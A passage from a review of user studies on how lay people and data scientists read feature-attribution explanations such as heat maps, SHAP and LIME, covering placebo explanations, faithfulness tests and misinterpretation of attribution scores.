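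Bars look like the better remedy for misreading, but readers may not want them. Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, asked five medical experts to sort 1,000 abstracts of medical articles by type of study, 200 each, with help from XLNet, a transformer from 2019. The displays showed the model's attention weights, which govern how much each token draws on the others. Researchers dispute the weights' value as explanations. For systematic reviews, the experts rated the highlighted words 2.58 out of 5 for helpfulness when the weights appeared as background colour and 1.75 when they appeared as bars under the words. Bars also frustrated the experts more than any other display. With only five experts, the results are tentative, and the study measured how helpful the displays seemed, not how accurately people read them.

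### The influence of neighbouring words

People read words in phrases, so if a heat map scores "New" and "York" separately, the colour of one might affect how important the other seems. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tested this with 150 sentences from Wikipedia and a supposed fact-checking model. They analysed the ratings of 64 crowdworkers who saw random scores and 36 who saw SHAP scores from BART, a transformer. The question and the seven-point scale were the same as before.

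They extended the earlier statistical model to include the difference in colour between the rated word and each neighbouring word. They estimated the effect of this difference separately for neighbours that formed a phrase with the rated word and for those that did not. Two words counted as a phrase if they belonged to the same small grammatical unit and occurred together unusually often, as in "ice hockey".

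When the scores were random, a word seemed less important next to an unrelated word that was darker, and more important next to one that was paler. This contrast effect occurred with neighbours on either side. A left neighbour in the same phrase had the opposite effect, which the researchers call assimilation: a darker one made the word seem more important. In "headquartered in New York since", a dark "New" would make a moderately coloured "York" seem more important, while a dark "since" would make it seem less important. Assimilation faded when the rated word was very dark or very pale. A right neighbour in the same phrase had no detectable effect.

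With SHAP scores, however, both assimilation and contrast came from right neighbours in the same phrase. Jacovi and colleagues suspect that this is because the SHAP scores of nearby words depend on each other, whereas random scores do not. Two of the three significant effects with random scores were also only just significant (p = 0.038 and 0.049). The experiment gives good reason to think that neighbouring words affect readers' judgements, but a designer could not use it to predict whether a given neighbour will cause assimilation or contrast. The researchers describe the study as a proof of existence for one plausible setting, but they still question whether tools should go on scoring text word by word.

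Some earlier findings held up better. Word length and order affected the ratings with both random and SHAP scores. So did capital letters and grammatical role, which had previously mattered only in German. Word length has now distorted ratings in all five datasets from the two papers. Sentence length and colour rank had no significant effect with the random scores on Wikipedia sentences.

### Feeling that one understands

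Readers could allow for the difficulty of interpreting heat maps if they knew about it, but psychologists have reason to expect that readers will overestimate how well they understand them. In 2002 Rozenblit and Keil described an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand mechanical devices and natural phenomena in detail, then lower their estimates of their understanding when asked to explain how these work.

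Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion among people reading SHAP explanations of predictions from tabular data rather than text. Participants saw a spreadsheet of 16 loan requests, each with a default risk predicted by a random forest. Red cells had raised the predicted risk and blue cells had lowered it, and hovering over a cell showed by how much. Forty people took part by video call with a moderator, and 107 crowdworkers took part alone.

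Everyone explored the explanations and rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7. They then wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model worked, answered eight questions about what it would predict in new cases, and saw their results. They rated their understanding again after each step. The crowdworkers also gave an initial rating after seeing the predictions without explanations.

| Average self-rating after | With a moderator | Alone |
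|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions only | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an account of the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The people with a moderator averaged 2.85 correct answers out of eight, and the crowdworkers averaged 2.66. Guessing would have given 1.86, so both groups had learned something about the model, but not much. Writing an account significantly lowered the ratings only in the moderated group, who spent more time on it. Answering the questions didn't lower the ratings in either group. After the crowdworkers saw the correct answers, 67% of them lowered their ratings, and the group's ratings ended up lower than they had been before it saw any explanations.

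Part of that last fall may be disappointment at a poor score on a hard test. Chromik and colleagues also had no group that took the test without explanations. The crowdworkers rated their understanding at 4.33 after seeing only predictions, so most of their overconfidence may have had nothing to do with SHAP. The rating rose by 0.42 points after they saw explanations, and some of that may reflect the extra time with the data. People came to doubt themselves after seeing the answers, not after attempting the questions. This result bears most directly on heat maps, because someone who reads one at work seldom gets to see how well they have understood the model.

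### What the explanation leaves out

Each score in Chromik and colleagues' spreadsheet applied to one loan request, but some participants inferred general rules from the scores. One rule was that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, which overlooked the effect of another feature. The shading came with no warning that it could not support such rules.

Xuan, Small and colleagues studied this tendency directly in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. They showed 200 lay people in Britain four kinds of explanation for models that predicted the risk of chronic disease from a table of seven measurements. They chose a logistic regression and a decision tree because both were simple enough to explain exactly, so any misunderstanding had to come from the reader or the display. The explanation closest to a heat map was a feature-importance bar chart, which ranked the measurements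 by how much the model relied on them overall.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge one of them, for example that the model used all seven measurements and relied most on glucose. The other required information that the explanation didn't give, for example that a higher body mass index and more insulin would raise the predicted risk. The bars showed how much each measurement mattered but not whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk, so the correct answer for the second statement was "impossible to infer".

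With feature importance, 68% of participants correctly judged statements that the chart could settle. For statements it couldn't settle, Xuan and colleagues' regression coefficients imply that only about 20% answered correctly, compared with 33% for random guessing. Participants who wrongly answered true or false to these statements were also more confident than those who recognized that the chart didn't give the answer. Skill at judging the first kind of statement did not prevent errors on the second. The two kinds of explanation that participants found easiest, feature importance and a map of how two measurements affected the prediction, were also among those they most often over-interpreted.

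People probably read the chart better than the 20% suggests. Most adults have heard that a high body mass index is bad for health, so some participants may have answered from general knowledge, much as the crowdworkers did when they marked down a red full stop. Others may have avoided "cannot infer" because it felt like giving up, although participants chose it for nearly two of the eight statements on average.

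Neither study shows how large these errors would be with text, but token-level explanations leave similar gaps. The heat maps in the sentiment experiments used only shades of red, so they could not show whether a word had pushed the model towards "positive" or "negative". A reader would naturally infer the direction from the word's meaning. The scores for one review also don't show how the model treats the same word in another. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) lists other research in which non-experts drew general conclusions about a model from explanations of single predictions, or inferred more from highlights than the highlights supported.

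A feeling of understanding can also increase trust. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), participants rated both their understanding and their trust in the AI higher when visual explanations came with text written by a language model than when they saw the visual explanations alone. A mediation analysis indicated that the text increased trust by increasing perceived understanding. Both measures were self-ratings, like those that Chromik and colleagues' crowdworkers gave before they saw their results.

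## Can readers tell a genuine explanation from a random or mismatched one?

Random highlights have no connection to a model's computation, so they should be the easiest unreliable explanations to notice. In *Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments*, Rahimi and Jain (2022) mixed genuine and random highlights and counted how often readers accepted each.

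In one study, researchers used RoBERTa, a transformer trained to classify sentiment, to label ten Amazon and Tripadvisor reviews as positive or negative. In five reviews, they highlighted the five words with the highest gradient scores. In the other five, they highlighted random words, excluding the five with the highest scores. Every highlight looked the same, regardless of the word's score. The 56 participants, recruited through email lists, saw each review with its label and judged whether the highlighted words strongly suggested that label.

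On average, participants accepted 4.02 of the five genuine explanations and rejected 2.41 of the five random ones, for a score of 6.43 out of ten. Someone who accepted every explanation would have scored 5, which was also the most common score. Participants differed widely on the random explanations, rejecting anywhere from none to all five.

### Poor discrimination or a lenient standard?

A reader may accept a random explanation because it looks just like a genuine one, or because it looks odd but not odd enough to reject. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgements, separates these two causes. It assumes that every explanation seems odd to the reader to some degree, that random ones seem odder on average, and that the reader rejects any explanation whose oddness exceeds a personal threshold.

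Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average oddness of random and genuine explanations, in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is how far the reader's threshold is from the midpoint between those two averages. A positive criterion means the reader leans towards accepting explanations.

If a rejected random explanation counts as a hit and a rejected genuine one as a false alarm, the hit rate is 2.41/5, or 0.48, and the false-alarm rate is 0.98/5, or 0.20. The function *z* converts each proportion into a position on the standard bell curve:

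*d′* = *z*(0.482) − *z*(0.196) ≈ −0.05 + 0.86 ≈ 0.8

*c* = −½ [*z*(0.482) + *z*(0.196)] ≈ 0.45

Rahimi and Jain did not make this calculation, which is approximate and based on group averages. Averaging over people with different thresholds tends to understate a typical individual's sensitivity.

A sensitivity of zero would mean that readers could not tell genuine explanations from random ones. At 0.8, a reader who saw one of each side by side would pick the genuine one about 72% of the time. The positive criterion confirms that participants were lenient, but this lowered their accuracy only slightly. With the same sensitivity and a neutral threshold, they would have judged 66% of the explanations correctly instead of 64%. They would have accepted 34% of the random explanations instead of 52%, but they would also have rejected 34% of the genuine ones instead of 20%. Urging readers to be more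 suspicious would therefore mostly lead them to reject more genuine explanations in exchange for accepting fewer random ones.

### What the participants were judging

Participants answered a question about plausibility. One review complained that a customer support team was "absolutely worthless" and had not processed a promised refund. If random highlights in a review like this fell on "issue" and "refund", a reader could reasonably say that they suggested a negative label, even if RoBERTa had not used those words. Rahimi and Jain would score that answer as a mistake.

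Participants may also have said yes because they agreed with the label. They could read the whole review, and RoBERTa was probably right about most or all of the ten reviews, since it was 95% accurate on its own test set. Rahimi and Jain describe a yes sometimes as agreement with the highlighted words and sometimes with the prediction. Both problems could make participants look more gullible than they were.

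The design also made the task easier than it would be in practice, because leaving the true top five words out of the random explanations probably removed many of the strongest emotional words. A false explanation would be more dangerous if it highlighted exactly the words a person would choose when the model had relied on something else. If it looked as convincing as the genuine explanation, a reader who judged by plausibility would have a sensitivity of zero. Sensitivity could even be negative for the newsgroup classifier that had learned to rely on "Posting" and "Host", because a false map that coloured religious words would look better than the true one.

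It's also unclear how faithful the genuine explanations were. Rahimi and Jain report no test of whether RoBERTa's output depended on the highlighted words. They also used the plain gradient, which showed the strongest position bias on random strings in the study by Kamp and colleagues. So the experiment shows how well 56 people distinguished gradient highlights from random ones in ten reviews. With only five random examples, one or two unusual draws could have noticeably changed the result.

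Rahimi and Jain suspect that participants invented links between the random words and the label. Their survey didn't collect participants' reasons, but a later user study, *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025), observed something similar with words that did predict a classifier's output. Participants who couldn't make sense of the highlighted words either ignored them or made up explanations with no basis in the model's behaviour.

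### Placebo explanations

People may be influenced by an explanation whether or not they believe it. Researchers test this with a placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but carries no information about the prediction. The idea goes back to a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copying machine. For a small request, 60% agreed when the researcher gave no reason, 94% when the reason was being in a rush, and 93% when it was the empty "because I have to make copies". For a larger request, the content of the reason made a difference.

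*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested whether placebo explanations affect trust in a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people, in three groups of ten, chose meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations, one saw informative ones, and one saw placebos such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." Median agreement that the app and its algorithm were trustworthy was 3 out of 5 without explanations and 4 with either kind. Four people in each group that saw explanations chose the salad, and nobody in the group without explanations did.

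The groups were very small, and one of the placebos had some content. People read that they would reach the best result with the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it. This doesn't explain how the algorithm works, but it does present the salad as the better choice. The four people in the placebo group who chose the salad said they had wanted the best possible result for the mother.

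Randomly highlighted words make a cleaner placebo because they add no such claim. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked crowdworkers to decide whether hotel reviews were real or invented, with advice from a linear classifier that was right 87% of the time. A linear classifier adds up a weight for each word, so a heat map of the largest weights describes it accurately, although this one did not show which weights were positive and which were negative. Each display was shown to 80 people, who each judged 20 reviews. They agreed with the classifier 78.7% of the time when they saw the genuine heat map and 73.4% when the same number of words were coloured at random.

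Both figures were significantly higher than for people who saw only the classifier's label. The label-only group got 61.9% of the reviews right. If they followed right advice at least as often as wrong advice, as Lai and Tan report, they could have agreed with the classifier at most about 66% of the time. Random colours therefore produced more than half of the increase in agreement. The remaining five percentage points suggest that people got some information from the real weights. One participant noticed in the training examples that the invented review contained many highlighted uses of "my" and "I".

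### When a placebo fails

Random highlights don't always win people over. In an experiment by Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, participants labelled 15 tweets as offensive or inoffensive, then labelled them again with a classifier's advice. There were three classifiers, one of which was nearly always wrong because the researchers had trained it on reversed labels. Each of the 286 people whose answers counted saw one classifier with genuine highlights, random highlights or none. Afterwards they answered a 19-item questionnaire about their trust in the system, with these average scores:

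| Classifier's accuracy | Genuine highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Random highlights reduced trust relative to genuine ones only for the classifier with 76% accuracy. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that its frequent mistakes made people pay more attention and so notice the nonsensical highlights too. Neither kind of highlight raised self-reported trust for any classifier, and the classifier's accuracy affected trust more than the highlights did.

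People reported the same trust in the system with genuine and random highlights, but they behaved differently. With the 97%-accurate classifier, they changed a correct label to the classifier's wrong one in 36% of the possible cases with genuine highlights, 17% with random highlights and 6% with none. But each group had about 32 people, and a classifier this accurate gave each person only about one chance to adopt a wrong label. Papenmeier and colleagues call their behavioural results ambiguous and highly variable.

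In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues gave some participants plausible but unfaithful explanations, which they call bogus, in a task about which Eurovision songs had won or lost. Participants tended to follow their own intuition, and those who saw bogus explanations were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw none.

These differences may arise partly because people know more about some tasks than others. Most people have firm ideas about which words are offensive, so a highlighted "the" in a tweet looks silly. Lai and Tan's participants had little to compare the highlights with, since people without help identified invented reviews only 51.1% of the time, no better than chance. If so, random explanations will be most persuasive on tasks where people most need the model's help. No experiment has yet tested this by varying people's knowledge of the task,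 and the studies also differed in their displays and in what they measured.

### Does the real content help?

A placebo can also show whether an explanation's content improves decisions. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) asked 796 crowdworkers which of two models would better predict the prices of new Airbnb listings. The experiment used tables rather than text. In each of ten comparisons, participants saw both models' predictions and errors for one listing, and a bar chart of the features that were supposedly important to each model.

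Some charts showed the real weights of ridge or lasso regressions, two kinds of linear model. Others showed SHAP scores for a more complex model, and the placebo charts showed random numbers. The percentages of correct choices were:

| Chart | 19 features | 27 features |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.5 | 60.2 |
| Ridge weights | 55.1 | 46.7 |
| Lasso weights | 54.1 | 54.3 |
| SHAP | 52.6 | 69.5 |

Over both sets of features, random charts led to 54.8% correct choices, compared with 50.9% for ridge, 54.2% for lasso and 61.6% for SHAP. With 27 features, random charts led to 60.2% correct choices, even though they contained no information. Dinu and colleagues suggest that people chose the model with the smaller error on the listing they were shown, against the instructions. That rule gives the right answer in six of the ten comparisons with 27 features and in five of the ten with 19. Without the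 placebo group, one might have credited SHAP with an improvement of nearly 20 percentage points over guessing in the 27-feature condition, when its lead over random charts was only nine.

Even those nine points may not be entirely due to SHAP. With 27 features, the two models in the SHAP condition had accuracy scores of 0.65 and 0.29 on new listings, while the ridge models had 0.61 and 0.46, so the SHAP group may have had an easier choice. With 19 features, the ridge models scored 0.448 and 0.440, so there was almost no difference to detect. The SHAP models were much further apart, at 0.63 and 0.43, but people still chose correctly only 52.6% of the time.

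A more recent experiment used mismatched explanations instead of random ones, but its judges were language models, not people. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to predict which of four ranges the error in a forecast of a household's weekly electricity use would fall into. In every condition, the judges received the input features, the SHAP values and the forecasting model's overall accuracy figures. In some conditions, they also received a written account of the SHAP values, either for the same forecast or for one from another week.

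| Written account | Correct | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.450 | 3.81 |
| For this forecast | 0.479 | 3.95 |
| For another forecast | 0.458 | 3.90 |

The differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Because the SHAP values were always available, the experiment shows only that putting them into prose added no detectable benefit, and it provides little evidence about whether the values themselves are useful. The task also left little room for a benefit to appear. The error was in the same range for 29 of the 60 forecasts, so a judge that always chose that range would have scored 0.483, better than all three conditions.

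Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text, not its content, raised the judges' confidence. The evidence is suggestive. Genuine accounts raised confidence significantly, but the increase for mismatched accounts fell just short of significance (p = 0.051), and the two increases did not differ significantly. The judges could have noticed that an account didn't match the SHAP values beside it, but they weren't asked to look for mismatches. People might do better or worse than these judges at noticing them.

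### Why reading cannot establish faithfulness

Readers cannot confirm that a heat map is faithful just by looking at it, however closely they look. For example, three classifiers could all give the review "Wonderful acting, superb script" a 0.95 probability of being positive. Classifier A responds only to "wonderful", B responds only to "superb", and either word alone is enough for C. A heat map that highlights only "wonderful" is faithful to A, false for B and incomplete for C. The reader would see the same text, label, probability and colours in all three cases, and so could not tell which classifier the heat map was explaining.

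General knowledge about classifiers can help readers a little in spotting a bad explanation. An accurate sentiment classifier probably uses words like "wonderful", so an attribution map that highlights only the commas is suspect. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore go too far when they claim that people cannot judge faithfulness at all. But this knowledge is about what classifiers usually do, so it will mislead readers when a particular classifier does something unusual.

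Changing the text and running the classifier again provides the missing evidence:

| Text given to the classifier | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| "Wonderful" removed | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Only "wonderful" kept | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

Removing the highlighted words tests comprehensiveness, and keeping only those words tests sufficiency. The map passes both tests for A and fails both for B. For C, it passes the sufficiency test but fails the comprehensiveness test because the two words are redundant.

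The results also need a comparison with random words. Papenmeier and colleagues gave their 97%-accurate classifier only the four highlighted words from each tweet. It returned its original label for 98% of the tweets when the highlights were genuine and 74% when they were random. Half of the tweets were offensive, so random guessing would have matched about 50%. Four random words from a tweet of about 15 evidently reveal a good deal about the label, and without this comparison, an attribution method that scored 74% might look good even though it did no better than random words.

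A map that passes such a test can still be misread. Sarpong and Commey point out that most attribution methods calculate associations relative to some reference data, whereas the effect of changing a feature is a causal question. A map can therefore fail a deletion test and still be correct by its method's own definition, like the earlier Shapley values for "terrible" and "awful". A classifier may also respond to a sentence with words deleted in ways it never does to an ordinary one.

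People who cannot run the model have weaker ways to check an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg describe one that compares the explanations for similar inputs that received similar outputs, on the assumption that the model reached those outputs in similar ways. If two nearly identical reviews get the same label but very different highlights, at least one set of highlights is suspect. But matching highlights would not prove that either set is faithful, since a method that always highlighted the first adjective would also produce them.

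## What do data scientists do when two explanations disagree?

Most participants in the experiments so far were lay people who saw one explanation at a time and could not check it. Data scientists can run a second attribution method, look up what each method calculates and often query the model itself, so if expertise helps anyone avoid being misled by unreliable explanations, it should help them.

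Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, all of whom used explanation methods such as LIME, SHAP and gradients in their daily work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often seen the methods disagree.

One interviewee described two explanations of a refused loan. In the first, a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal, and in the second it counted against refusal. The interviewee would trust the prediction if given the first explanation but not the second. That is a sensible response to each explanation, but it doesn't help decide which is true. The model and the prediction were the same in both cases, so whether the model looked sound depended on which explanation method the interviewee believed.

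### Choosing between two charts

Krishna and colleagues surveyed 25 people to find out how they choose between conflicting explanations. Thirteen came from universities and 12 from industry, and 20 of the 25 had used explanation methods in their work. The model being explained was a neural network trained to reproduce the risk ratings of COMPAS, a commercial tool that judges use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The network used seven features, including age, race and number of earlier crimes.

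Each participant saw five pairs of bar charts. The charts in a pair explained the same prediction using two of six methods. The methods were LIME, Kernel SHAP, Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient, and two variants of the gradient, SmoothGrad and Gradient × Input. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many points near the input, and Gradient × Input multiplies each feature's gradient by the feature's value.

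For each pair of methods, the researchers picked the defendant for whom the two rankings were most alike. Even so, participants judged in 68% of responses that the charts mostly or completely disagreed. Participants who saw any disagreement then chose which explanation to rely on or answered "it depends". When Kernel SHAP was an option, participants chose it 66.7% of the time, compared with 7.0% for Gradient × Input.

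Their reasons fell into three main groups:

- The method had a better theory or a more recent paper behind it (33%).
- The explanation matched their intuition (32%).
- LIME and SHAP are the methods to use on tables (23%).

The habit of using LIME and SHAP on tables arose because many models for tabular data are built from decision trees, which have no gradients to compute. But the model in the survey was a neural network, so the gradient methods worked on it too.

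People who choose between explanations by intuition pick the more plausible one, which can hide the faults that explanations are supposed to reveal. One participant noticed that Gradient × Input had given weight only to age and race, and thought this might be a sign of bias in the data. Someone who rejected that chart because it looked wrong would have missed the warning. But the warning might have been false, and participants couldn't check because they couldn't run the network. They answered "it depends" in 38% of cases, and this was arguably the best response available.

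The survey shows how people chose between the charts in each pair, but Krishna and colleagues did not establish which chart was more faithful. We therefore can't tell from it how often people chose the less faithful one.

### Twelve people out of fourteen

Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of responses revealed either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no idea how to resolve a disagreement. This figure comes from a question about everyday work at the end of the survey, not from the choices between charts. Of the 19 people who answered, all with experience of explanation methods, 14 had met disagreements at work. Seven of the 14 had personal rules for choosing a method, five had no way of resolving the conflict, and two would measure faithfulness. The 86% combines the first two groups, 12 of the 14 people. Even if the 14 had been a random sample of data scientists, the true share could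 plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 96%.

"Arbitrary" is also a harsh word for some of the rules. One person simply picked a favourite algorithm, but another relied on results in research papers. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, Krishna and colleagues write more cautiously that practitioners "often employ ad hoc heuristics". (The numbers given here are from the 2022 version.)

The two people who would measure faithfulness gave the most principled answer, but they would still have to choose a measure. According to *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, which compares such measures on tabular data, there are so many that users are unsure how to proceed.

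None of this is direct evidence about text. A chart can show all seven features of a defendant at once, but a review may contain a hundred words. Of the 19 people who described their work, 16 used explanations for tabular data and only six used them for text.

### When theory is a good reason

Data scientists can reasonably prefer a method for its theory, because different methods answer different questions. Suppose a risk score rises by 0.1 for each earlier conviction up to five, then stays level, and a defendant has 12 convictions. The gradient for convictions is zero, while Integrated Gradients, starting from a baseline of no convictions, attributes 0.5 of the score to them. If a lawyer asks whether striking one conviction from the record would lower the score, the gradient correctly shows that it would not. Integrated Gradients is the right method for explaining why the score is higher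 than that of someone with a clean record. A data scientist who went by intuition would probably reject the zero in both cases, because convictions seem like they ought to matter.

Some participants reasoned this way. One wrote that the choice depended on whether they wanted to compare the defendant with a baseline or understand the model's immediate local behaviour. Another objected that a gradient may be accurate only very close to the input, which is true and matters to anyone asking about larger changes.

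Others treated theory as a general sign of quality. Of the reasons for choosing Integrated Gradients, 86% were that its paper was better, for example because it came later and reported improvements over plain gradients. One participant called the method more rigorous than SmoothGrad because of its axioms. But Bilodeau and colleagues proved that scores satisfying an axiom such as completeness can still fail to show what the model would do if a feature changed.

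The defence holds under three conditions. The data scientist must have a definite question, preferably settled before seeing which explanation looks better. The quantity the method defines must answer that question. And the software must actually calculate that quantity, which Integrated Gradients failed to do on OLMoE, where its scores missed their required total by a wide margin. Kernel SHAP met the third condition unusually well in the survey, because with only seven features the researchers could cover all 128 combinations and obtain exact Shapley values. Exactness is not among the reasons Krishna and colleagues quote for choosing Kernel SHAP.

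The survey asked participants which explanation they would "rely on" but did not specify a purpose. Their answers may therefore make them look less thoughtful than they are at work, where they usually have a task. Testing this would require giving data scientists a task and seeing whether they use the explanations well.

### Explaining away a warning sign

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied how data scientists use explanation tools, though each participant had one tool rather than two that conflicted. The researchers added faults that data scientists had told them were common to a table of 1994 US census records, then trained models to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Eleven people at a large technology company explored the data and a model in a computational notebook, with a tutorial on their tool. Five used SHAP to explain a model built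 from many decision trees. Six used InterpretML to display a generalized additive model, which adds up one curve per feature and so can be shown without a separate explanation method.

The researchers asked about each problem and counted it as noticed if the participant expressed any confusion or suspicion, or wanted more tests.

| Problem | Participants who noticed it (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Age replaced by 38, the average, for 10% of high earners | 4 |
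| Model trained on data from 1994 | 10 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 |
| Education recorded twice, in two forms | 3 |
| Working hours sorted into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Too few errors to show how to improve the model | 8 |

The question asked whether the model would work well today, which gave a hint to the ten participants who doubted the old data. Participants noticed the four problems built into the features in 11 of 44 possible cases. Yet on average they rated their confidence that they understood the displays at 5.6 out of 7, and that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0.

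The false ages produced a sharp spike in predicted income at 38, which was visible in the charts. One participant commented on the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the data, found that it agreed with SHAP about age, and concluded that nothing was wrong. But the test and the model both used the altered ages, so agreement between the test and SHAP could not reveal the error. Several participants also trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available. Two others made little use of their tool because it didn't explain as much as they expected.

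### Scrambled charts

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning, using the same data, models and tools. About half saw genuine charts. For the others, the researchers rearranged the feature names on the charts of overall importance and the charts of single predictions, so that the least important features appeared to matter most.

People who saw the scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less confident that the explanations were. Kaur and colleagues call the first result reassuring because the mere presence of a chart wasn't enough to convince people. However, the scrambling changed only the explanations. Anyone who believed a scrambled chart had good reason to distrust the model, but the participants apparently did not consider that the chart might be wrong. The scrambling also made no detectable difference to how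 ready people thought the model was for use. Across the survey, about two-thirds of participants rated it on the ready side of the scale.

Some data scientists rationalized the false charts. One listed the features that a scrambled chart showed as important, including a college education, full-time work and being married, and thought that together they made sense as signs of a high income. Almost any ranking of these features could be rationalized this way, because most of them are plausibly related to earnings.

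Few people understood what the charts measured. For explanations of single predictions, 5.6% could accurately describe the axis that showed the scores, and 54.6% did not understand the charts at all. For charts of overall importance, only 1.9% described the axis accurately. People often took the scores for the model's predictions or for the true labels. (Many of the rest merely repeated the axis title, which may reflect a lack of effort as much as a lack of understanding.)

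The survey probably makes data scientists look somewhat worse than they are. The researchers discarded 56 of the 253 responses for repeated or meaningless text, and some careless answers may remain. Participants also saw screenshots instead of a working notebook, and their decision to deploy the model had no real consequences.

People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately, were less willing to deploy the model, and were less confident that the explanations and the model were reasonable. Kaur and colleagues describe both relationships between experience and confidence as strong, but the correlations were −0.17 and −0.27, so experience accounted for only about 3% and 7% of the variation in confidence. One participant with four years' experience still saw, in effect, "no red flags" and cited the scrambled charts as confirmation.

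### Good enough answers

A later experiment suggests that explanation tools can make experts less careful. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) gave 119 machine learning practitioners the same census task, with the false ages and the duplicated education feature. A control group had no explanation tool and had to find or write code for any explanations it wanted. Two groups had ready-made charts, one from SHAP and the other from a generalized additive model. Two more had interactive tools that let them edit a record and watch the prediction change, either Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard or Google's What-If Tool.

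The groups with ready-made charts spent a fifth as long on the task as the control group, and their answers about the data and the model were 17% less accurate. Kaur and colleagues attribute this to bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. Their example is a model that predicts who survived the *Titanic*, and the question is which change would switch its prediction for a 37-year-old passenger from survival to death. Someone who settles for the first plausible answer will choose raising the age to 70, but that wouldn't switch the prediction, because the passenger was in first class.

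The difference in time is weak evidence of carelessness because the control group had to write code. The difference in accuracy is harder to dismiss. People may have learned about the data by writing the code, in which case the charts did harm by letting people skip useful work. The control task may also have been hard enough that weaker participants dropped out, leaving an unusually able group, although the researchers supplied hints to prevent this.

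People who used the interactive tools also gave inaccurate answers, and they reported more mental effort and found the tools harder to use. Experience with machine learning or explanation tools didn't help in this experiment, though it did in the 2020 survey. People who answered accurately tended to be less confident and more sceptical. Both studies explored experience after the main analysis, so neither settles how much it helps, but the benefit seems modest at most.

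### From the model to the world

Many academic researchers misread attribution scores, even though they have more time than a data scientist with a deadline and reviewers check their work. A SHAP score shows how a feature affected a model's prediction, not how it affects the outcome in the world. For example, a classifier that predicts star ratings from phone reviews might give "battery" a high score. That alone doesn't establish that customers care about batteries, because an equally accurate classifier might rely on "charger", a word that appears in many of the same reviews.

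Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, counted how often business researchers treat attribution scores as evidence about the world. The current version of their review covers 181 papers, including work up to January 2026, that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME, mostly SHAP. They judged that 77 of the papers (42.5%) used the scores this way. The share was 16.1% among the 56 papers in leading journals, which implies about 54% among the rest. The gap may be due to stricter reviewing at the leading journals or to better training among the people who publish there.

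Human coders classified each paper, and GPT-5.2 did so separately. The researchers then re-examined every paper on which the two disagreed. For the language model's verdict, a paper counted as misuse only if it met four conditions:

- It never limited its interpretation to the model or warned readers against going further.
- It contained passages that inferred how features relate to the real outcome.
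- It drew recommendations for managers directly from the explanations.
- It received a severity rating of 4.

The last condition is unclear because the scale in the published prompt stops at 3. It presumably refers to the highest rating, but other researchers could not apply the rule exactly as written.

Wang and colleagues call these criteria strict, but they counted even cautious wording such as "Peer influence is associated with more downloads" as a claim about the world, although it doesn't suggest a cause. Some of the 77 papers may therefore contain loose phrasing more than real confusion, and some of their conclusions may be true. But papers also had to give advice to managers, which makes loose phrasing alone a less likely explanation, since advice about what to change only makes sense if the feature matters outside the model.

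Wang and colleagues created 81 artificial datasets with known relationships to test whether the inference is safe. SHAP and LIME were often right on average about the direction and relative strength of the features' effects, but they were sometimes badly wrong even when the model was accurate. Among the properties of the data, correlation between features was the main cause of these errors. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend using explanations to suggest hypotheses, then testing the hypotheses by other means. They cite a study of restaurant survival in which Zhang and Luo used SHAP to find promising features and a separate causal method to estimate their effects.

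They also found that when several equally accurate models gave similar explanations, those explanations were more likely to match the true relationships. A data scientist who doesn't know the truth can therefore use disagreement as a warning, by training a few more models and comparing their attribution scores. This check would not have caught the false ages in the census data, though, because any model that fitted those records well would have learned the same spike at 38.

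## Do highlighted words help people catch a model's wrong answers?

A moderator who uses a toxicity classifier must decide whether to accept its prediction about a particular comment, and seldom needs to understand the whole classifier to do so. Highlighted words would help if they looked sensible beside right predictions and odd beside wrong ones, but would do harm if they made every prediction look better supported than it was.

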